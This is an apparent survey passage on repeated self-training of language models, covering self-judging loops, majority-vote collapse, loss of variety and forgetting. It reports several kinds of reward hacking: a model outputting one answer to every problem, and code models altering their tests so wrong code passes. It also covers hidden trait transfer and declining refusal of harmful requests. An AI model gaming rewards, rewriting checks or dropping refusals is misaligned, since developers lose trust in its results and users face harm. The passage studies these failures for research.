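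The gains can also disappear when length is controlled for. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters judged its own answers for three rounds. Its length-controlled win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. For a second model, Zephyr, the rates were 15.4%, 14.1% and 14.0%. Results from the paper's own method, which takes its rewards from DPO instead of a written judgement, also got worse in the third round. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have been partly to blame.

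A simplified theory shows what self-grading does if the judge knows nothing beyond what the writer knows. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) takes the reward for an answer to be the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Putting that reward into the ideal solution for a KL penalty β gives

$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\,e^{\log p_t(y)/\beta} = p_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If an answer starts at 60% and its only rival at 40%, its probability rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Repeated majority votes would have much the same effect. A judge that reads an answer and reasons about it can do better, but only where its verdicts differ from the probabilities the model already assigns.

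### When agreement is the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority answer as the pseudo-label in online reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and received a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the majority. R-Zero also took its labels from a majority vote, and only 63% of them were correct by the third round.

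On two of the three training sets, this matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. On the largest and hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. At the moment of collapse, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply.

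The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward. A model that gives its majority answer 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6, while one that answers 7 to everything receives 1. This is an extreme version of the shortcut in the worked example, because the same answer works on every problem.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that hard problems speed up the collapse because it is much easier for the model to make its answers agree than to solve the problems. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse over three passes through the data, and its accuracy was comparable to that from training on the whole set with true answers. They could identify those problems without an answer key by measuring how often the model's answers agreed.

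In another experiment, the labels were made once, from the original model's votes, and were not updated as the model changed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The later model's labels were therefore no more useful than the original model's, and using the later labels made the collapse possible.

### Self-judged rounds against true labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, published in June 2026, compares self-judged rounds with training on correct labels. Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions to each logic puzzle and judged every solution 16 times. A solution could be the chosen half of a DPO pair if its share of favourable verdicts reached a threshold, or the rejected half if its share of unfavourable verdicts did. Each round continued from the previous model and reused the same puzzles, which involved two or three people. The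 test puzzles involved two to eight.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| One self-judged round | 40.7 |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3 |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1 |
| One round with true labels | 46.6 |
| One self-judged round, then one with true labels | 53.2 |
| Two self-judged rounds, then one with true labels | 52.6 |

The self-judged figures come from the best of four thresholds, so they look better than the typical result. In the third round, only one threshold improved on the second-round model, and by less than the variation between repeated tests. The other three lowered accuracy. Averaged over the four thresholds, accuracy was 39.6% after the first round, 42.2% after the second and 42.4% after the third.

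The judge's verdicts on the 100 solutions improved markedly after the first round. That should have widened the generation-verification gap, yet the gains still faded. One reason may be that the judge still rejected 19 of the 50 correct solutions after training. If it rejects every correct solution to a puzzle, that puzzle can't provide a useful pair.

True labels still improved the model after the self-judged rounds had stopped helping, so the model itself could still improve. Running a second self-judged round before using the true labels did not change the result.

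Adding more first-round data didn't overcome the judge's mistakes either. When Gemma 3 4B was trained in a single round on 5,000 to 40,000 self-labelled pairs from a broader set of reasoning problems, accuracy mostly rose up to 20,000 pairs. Between 20,000 and 40,000, it declined slightly on two of the five tests, the logic puzzles and a set of word problems with tables. The paper attributes the decline to repetitive data and wrong verdicts.

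### Which remedies work

Of the remedies with direct evidence, early stopping on problems with known answers takes the fewest resources. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on all the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this small set was enough to avoid the collapse. Early stopping preserves the best result the reward can produce but doesn't improve the reward itself.

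The held-out answers need to come from outside the loop. Yuan and colleagues also stopped training early, but they used another language model, Claude 2, to choose when. If Claude 2 also rated long answers higher, it would not have marked answers down for growing longer.

New labels improve the reward itself. The evidence from Wolf and colleagues is well controlled, but it comes from small models and simulated people. The number of labels matters less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that *M* comparisons can support at a KL divergence of *K*. Leaving out constants, it is

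$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

In experiments, the best true reward closely followed the square root of log *M* as the number of comparisons, *M*, grew from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase raises the square root by only 40%. The formula also implies that doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence, so a developer who loosens the KL penalty much faster than that risks overoptimisation.

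The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, and the experiments used labels only for the original model's answers. In repeated rounds that assumption fails, because the labelled answers are ones that an earlier reward model favoured. Wolf and colleagues' gains from the latest labels alone suggest that the choice of answers to label can matter as much as the number of labels.

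Developers can check a model's code by running it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved a great deal when trained on data from a larger model. Training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own outputs was "not helpful" and could even make it worse. Meta then added execution feedback. The model wrote tests along with its code, a computer ran them, and the model revised its work when a test failed. According to the report, each round then produced a better model and better data for the next.

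This is the clearest case of an outside check making a failing loop useful, though the evidence is a developer's account of its own pipeline, not a controlled comparison. However, when code failed a test, the model could change the test to suit the code instead of fixing the code, so a wrong program could pass a wrong test. Tests from another source would prevent this, but they don't prevent overfitting to a small set of problems, which happened in ReST-EM's second round of programming.

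A proof checker is stricter than a check of the final answer, because it examines every step and rejects a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. It can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement if the formal version of a problem doesn't match the intended one.

Combining verifiers has the weakest support over several rounds. Two verifiers that each accept 5% of wrong answers will both accept only 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but still 5% if they make the same mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models within a single round. Over four rounds, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scores of small reward models did no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, taking the average or the lowest score performed nearly as well as pooling all the labels, but required running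 every round's reward model throughout training.

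## Loss of variety, forgetting and inherited traits over many rounds

Even an error-free proof checker tests only whether proofs are valid. It doesn't measure how many kinds of proof the model can write, whether the model can still write a poem, or whether it refuses to help with a crime. All of these can change from round to round even if every training example is correct.

### How correct data can still change a model

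In an ideal round, accepted answers keep their odds relative to one another, so two correct methods should stay in the same proportion. Real rounds upset this balance, partly through the sampling temperature. At 0.7, the temperature that Singh and colleagues used, the odds between two tokens rise to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 60% of the time and by another 40% of the time, and the first token of the solution settles which. If each new model copies its training data exactly, the proportions in the data change like this:

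| | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method (%) | 60 | 64 | 70 | 77 | 84 | 92 |
| Second method (%) | 40 | 36 | 30 | 23 | 16 | 8 |

The second method almost disappears even though every solution is correct. Restarting from the original model doesn't help, because each restarted model learns the proportions in the latest data. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would keep the proportions steady on average, but rare methods would still disappear by chance, as they do in model collapse.

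The verifier can also select for a property that nobody intended. If short solutions pass 60% of the time and long ones 50%, each round multiplies the odds of a short solution by 1.2. Over five rounds, short solutions would go from half of the data to 71%.

The verifier checks only the model's answers to prompts in the training set. But the same weights produce its answers to every prompt, so training on mathematics also changes its poems and its replies to dangerous requests. If the training set contains no prompts of these kinds, nothing in the loop corrects those changes.

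### Higher accuracy with less variety

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in repeated rounds on everyday knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the first round, they fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per question, and training continued from that model. One version of the method used fine-tuning on the correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third alternated between the two.

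The table gives pass@1 for Mistral-7B after the first round and in the best later round.

| Task | Round 1 (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | DPO (%) | Alternating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| Grade-school word problems | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Programming | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Accuracy generally levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. Wu and colleagues then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each test problem that it had missed but a later model had solved. The first-round model solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the later rounds mostly taught the model to choose answers it could already produce.

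This test provides little evidence on the everyday-knowledge questions, because each has five options and 16 random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. The conclusion is more convincing on the other tasks, but the rounds can still be useful there. A model with a success rate of only about 5% on a problem has a 95% chance of solving it within 64 attempts, and training the model to solve it reliably is a real improvement.

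Wu and colleagues measured variety in three ways:

- the share of word sequences, from one to five words long, that are different from one another
- the average difference in meaning between answers, according to a separate network that turns each answer into a list of numbers
- for mathematics, the share of equations that are different from one another

All three measures fell over the rounds for Mistral-7B, whichever way it was trained. However, the first and third can fall simply because there are more correct solutions to repeat one another. In the baker's problem, the three solutions accepted in round one contain six equations, all different, for a score of 1. The six accepted in round two contain eleven equations, only three of them different, for a score of 0.27. The model did lose a method, but part of the drop came from having more correct solutions.

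The wrong answers are a better test of whether variety was lost. A model gives fewer wrong answers as it improves, which should raise their variety score. But their variety fell too, so the loss is probably real.

Wu and colleagues tested the models trained on grade-school word problems on a less familiar subject, competition algebra, at five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the algebra fell over the rounds with fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO. They argue that DPO made the models worse at the hardest problems, because the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. The gap alone doesn't show this, since it can widen even when accuracy improves at both levels. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the relative gap would grow from 75% to 78%.

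Model size may also matter. When Wu and colleagues ran the alternating method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its answers also became less varied, but its accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics rose. A loss of variety therefore doesn't always worsen performance on new problems, at least over five rounds.

### Evidence that models keep their range

Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L trained with ReST-EM had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k they tested, though the gap was usually largest at k = 1. If the rounds had made the model worse at finding rare solutions, pass@k should have fallen for large k.

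The ReST-EM experiments compared the finished model with the original, not the third round with the first, so later rounds could have lost some of what the first had gained. ReST-EM also has features that protect variety, including a cap on solutions per problem and an answer key to check them against. Checking against correct answers prevented the fall in pass@k that Song and colleagues saw when models judged their own outputs.

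The results of Wu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues are also compatible because they measure different things. Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, regardless of the methods used. In the baker's problem, the second-round model no longer counts in bags, but it is more likely to find the right answer in any given number of attempts.

### Five distinct outputs in a hundred

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper loss. Its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reads a passage and lists which of its own layers to update to remember it. In each round, the model proposes ten lists for each of 50 passages. The researchers try every list, score the updated model on questions about the passage, and train on pairs of better and worse lists. The full reward also subtracts points for forgetting earlier passages, while a simpler version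 rewards only learning the new one.

The text and the table in the paper's appendix contradict each other on which version lost variety faster. The appendix table's second-round figures match the paper's other tables only if its two row labels are swapped, so the table here swaps them. It gives the number of distinct lists across 100 test passages for models that choose whole layers and for models that choose between the two halves of each layer.

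| Choice | Reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Full | 64 | 82 | 39 | 5 |
| Layers | Learning only | 85 | 85 | 69 | 33 |
| Half-layers | Full | 93 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| Half-layers | Learning only | 96 | 95 | 76 | 7 |

The full reward lost variety faster with whole layers, as the text states, but more slowly with half-layers. The loss by round four is large in both cases, but the experiment doesn't support a general claim about which reward causes it.

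Variety also did not track performance. The model that produced only five distinct lists correctly answered 36.5% of the questions about each new passage, slightly more than in round one. The half-layer model with the full reward produced 99 distinct lists in round three, but its accuracy had fallen from 35.1% to 6.7%. A few good lists may be enough for this task, but a reasoning model needs different solutions for different problems.

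The training method, which is related to DPO, is meant to limit this narrowing. It stops raising the odds of the preferred list over the other once they have grown by a set factor, which is *e*, or about 2.7, at the setting Wang and colleagues used. But every round makes the latest model the new reference, so the limit resets. If one list beat another in all four rounds, its odds over the other could rise by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. Still, the limit seems to help within a round. In a one-round comparison of training methods, fine-tuning on the best lists left 14 distinct lists in its worst setting, while this method always left at least 65.

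### Skills that disappear between rounds

A model can also lose skills that the loop doesn't train. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on programming problems and compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the latest one. The two methods scored similarly on the training task's test set, but restarting did substantially better on the separate HumanEval test.

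The restarted models showed no major loss on any of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which was used to check for wider damage. The model trained on mathematics did better than the original when it reasoned in writing. These tasks test reasoning, so they would not reveal a change in writing style or in how the model handles dangerous requests.

Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that restarting from the base model worked better. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write emails, reviews and other texts in a particular person's style. They compared one round of training from the base model with one round from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. Starting from the checkpoint gave 96% of the average score reached from the base model, and worse results on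 all four tasks. They suggest that a fresh start lets the model find new ways of reasoning. The study is weaker evidence about later rounds because it tested only one round, and the checkpoint had learned from another model's reasoning rather than from its own in earlier rounds.

Restarting doesn't preserve a skill that the data no longer cover. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes five versions of a chat model. For the early versions, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the previous version and fine-tuned on the highest-reward answer. The third version, trained only on the second version's answers, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, even though the reward had continued to improve.

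According to the report, each version started from the base model, so the loss can't have come from training the same weights over several rounds. More likely, the second version's answers contained too few good rhymes, or the reward model didn't favour them. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The report states that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures. The developers noticed the loss by reading the model's output, so they may have missed other losses.

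*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that its developers usually sampled from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes used the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill. If the latest model has become worse at poetry, for example, another checkpoint can generate the poems for the next round.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that have nothing to do with it, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

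1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Have it continue thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student, which starts from the same weights as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although the word never appeared in its training data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and written reasoning, the kinds of data that self-training loops use.

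A simplified calculation explains why the shared starting weights matter. Suppose earlier training turned the original weights θ into the teacher's weights θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On an input *x*, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight. A student that starts at θ and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs changes its weights by a positive multiple of

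$$J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta$$

To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its inner product with Δ:

$$\Delta^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta = \lVert J(x)\,\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever *x* is about, so copying the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. Some of that movement can transfer the trait. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its sensitivities are different. Real training takes many steps on sampled and filtered text, so the calculation explains why transfer can happen but not how strong it will be.

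Restarting each round from the same base model recreates these conditions, with the latest model as the teacher and the base model it came from as the student. The restart removes the latest model's weights, but training on its answers may bring back some of what it had learned. Filtering the answers for correctness won't prevent this, and neither will removing every mention of the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the transfer of preferences and even misalignment through data filtered in this way.

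### How strong the effect is

The effect is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the corrected matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where α is a scaling constant and the rank *r* limits how complex the correction BA can be. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, transfer was strongest at a moderate rank and weaker above and below it. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, it disappeared. They also found none in Llama 3.1.

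Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the student named them in 50.4% of its answers when the tests used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the tests left it out.

If these results hold generally, subliminal learning is less of a risk in loops that train all of a model's weights than in loops that use LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method that service uses.

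Traits usually don't transfer from teacher to student when the two start from different base models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the effect as absent in that case, but more recent work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

A trait that passes from one model to the next can still fade over repeated rounds. If each round passes on 80% of the trait's strength, 41% is left after four rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave models one of seven traits, from mystical optimism to hatred of humanity, and trained them repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs. With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits usually persisted or faded, and grew only in rare runs with particular settings. With DPO, they reliably grew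 if training continued from the latest model, but persisted or faded if each round restarted. Restarting therefore seems to prevent a trait from building up, though the trait may still persist.

### Safety behaviour across rounds

Researchers have measured refusal of dangerous requests more often than any other unchecked behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model writes coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every model became less safe on tests of harmful requests, including requests for malicious code. When they ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

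The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the decline looks more like forgetting than learning from bad examples, although hidden signals in the data could also contribute. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar change in an agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

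*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports larger declines in models that had already learned to refuse. Qwen, Gemma and Llama models initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests, but only about 70–75% after 500 steps of self-training. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps. It occurred across these models and with both training methods tested, so a quirk of one model or method is unlikely to explain it.

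Smaller declines can easily be noise. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), the refusal rate fell by 10 points on a test with ten harmful prompts, a difference of one prompt. A larger test, with 50 prompts and four answers to each, was still unreliable. Three runs of it on the same saved models, which had been trained on their own majority votes, gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second was statistically significant. The paper concludes only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. Noise of that size could explain a single 10-point fall on a small test, but it is much too small to explain a 25-point fall across several model families.

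Few experiments compare the safety effects of later data and first-round data. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) does so with models that repeatedly learn from a teacher that changes along with them. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the first teacher's 20 answers were all safe. In control experiments, compliance fell slightly when the models were fine-tuned on those 20 answers for several passes, and it didn't rise when the teacher stayed frozen. Updating the teacher caused the harm in these experiments, and more training on first-round data was safer. Standard tests of general ability may not reveal the problem, according to the paper.

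Repeated self-training does not always reduce safety. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a loop that trains a model on dilemmas about safe behaviour, with the model as its own judge. The harmfulness score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, and the score on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents fell from 79.1 to 3.8. General ability held up. The loop improved safety because it selected for safety, whereas a loop that selects only for correct code does nothing to preserve refusals.

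### What each remedy protects and what it costs

Restarting from the base model protects what that model could already do and prevents small side effects from adding up in the weights. It can't restore anything missing from the latest data, such as rhyming in Llama 2, or provide safety training that the base model hasn't had. Each restart also discards anything the last model learned that doesn't show in its answers, and the new model has to learn the task again.

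Mixing in earlier data protects skills and methods that later models have stopped using. In the temperature example above, if a quarter of each round's data keeps the original 60:40 split between methods, the second method makes up 25% of the data after five rounds instead of 8%, and eventually levels off at about 17%. However, a quarter of the training no longer goes to the newest answers, and older ones may contain more bad reasoning. Earlier self-generated answers can also carry the traits of the model that wrote them. Human-written answers avoid that risk, but they cost more, and Singh and colleagues found that a model learned less from them than from its own solutions.

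A KL penalty preserves the balance between answers with the same reward, as long as the reference model stays fixed. If the reference splits 60:40 between two such answers, that split remains the target in every round. If each round's model becomes the next reference, any loss of variety carries over into the new target. The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training, so it does not directly protect refusals if the loop trains only on mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually made little difference to forgetting.

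The penalty also limits improvement. With β at 1, the success rate on the baker's problem cannot exceed 62%, however many rounds the developer runs with the original model as the reference. Llama 2's training also used a fixed reference, but with a small penalty: β was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

Sampling for variety keeps rare methods from disappearing from the data. Developers can raise the temperature, though the best setting may change as the model changes. For a Llama 2 chat model already trained with reinforcement learning, the best of 10 to 100 sampled answers had the highest reward at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. Drawing more samples also helps, up to a point. When Salemi and colleagues increased the number per prompt from 8 to 128, average performance rose and then fell, possibly because the accepted answers had become too varied.

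A more direct approach is to group answers by method and keep the best in each group. Havrilla and colleagues describe search algorithms that do this, and argue that selecting for quality alone limits how far a model can improve itself. The drawback is that unusual answers are more often bad. In round two of the baker's problem, one of the six accepted solutions relies on lucky rounding. If the developers kept one solution per method, it would be one of two.
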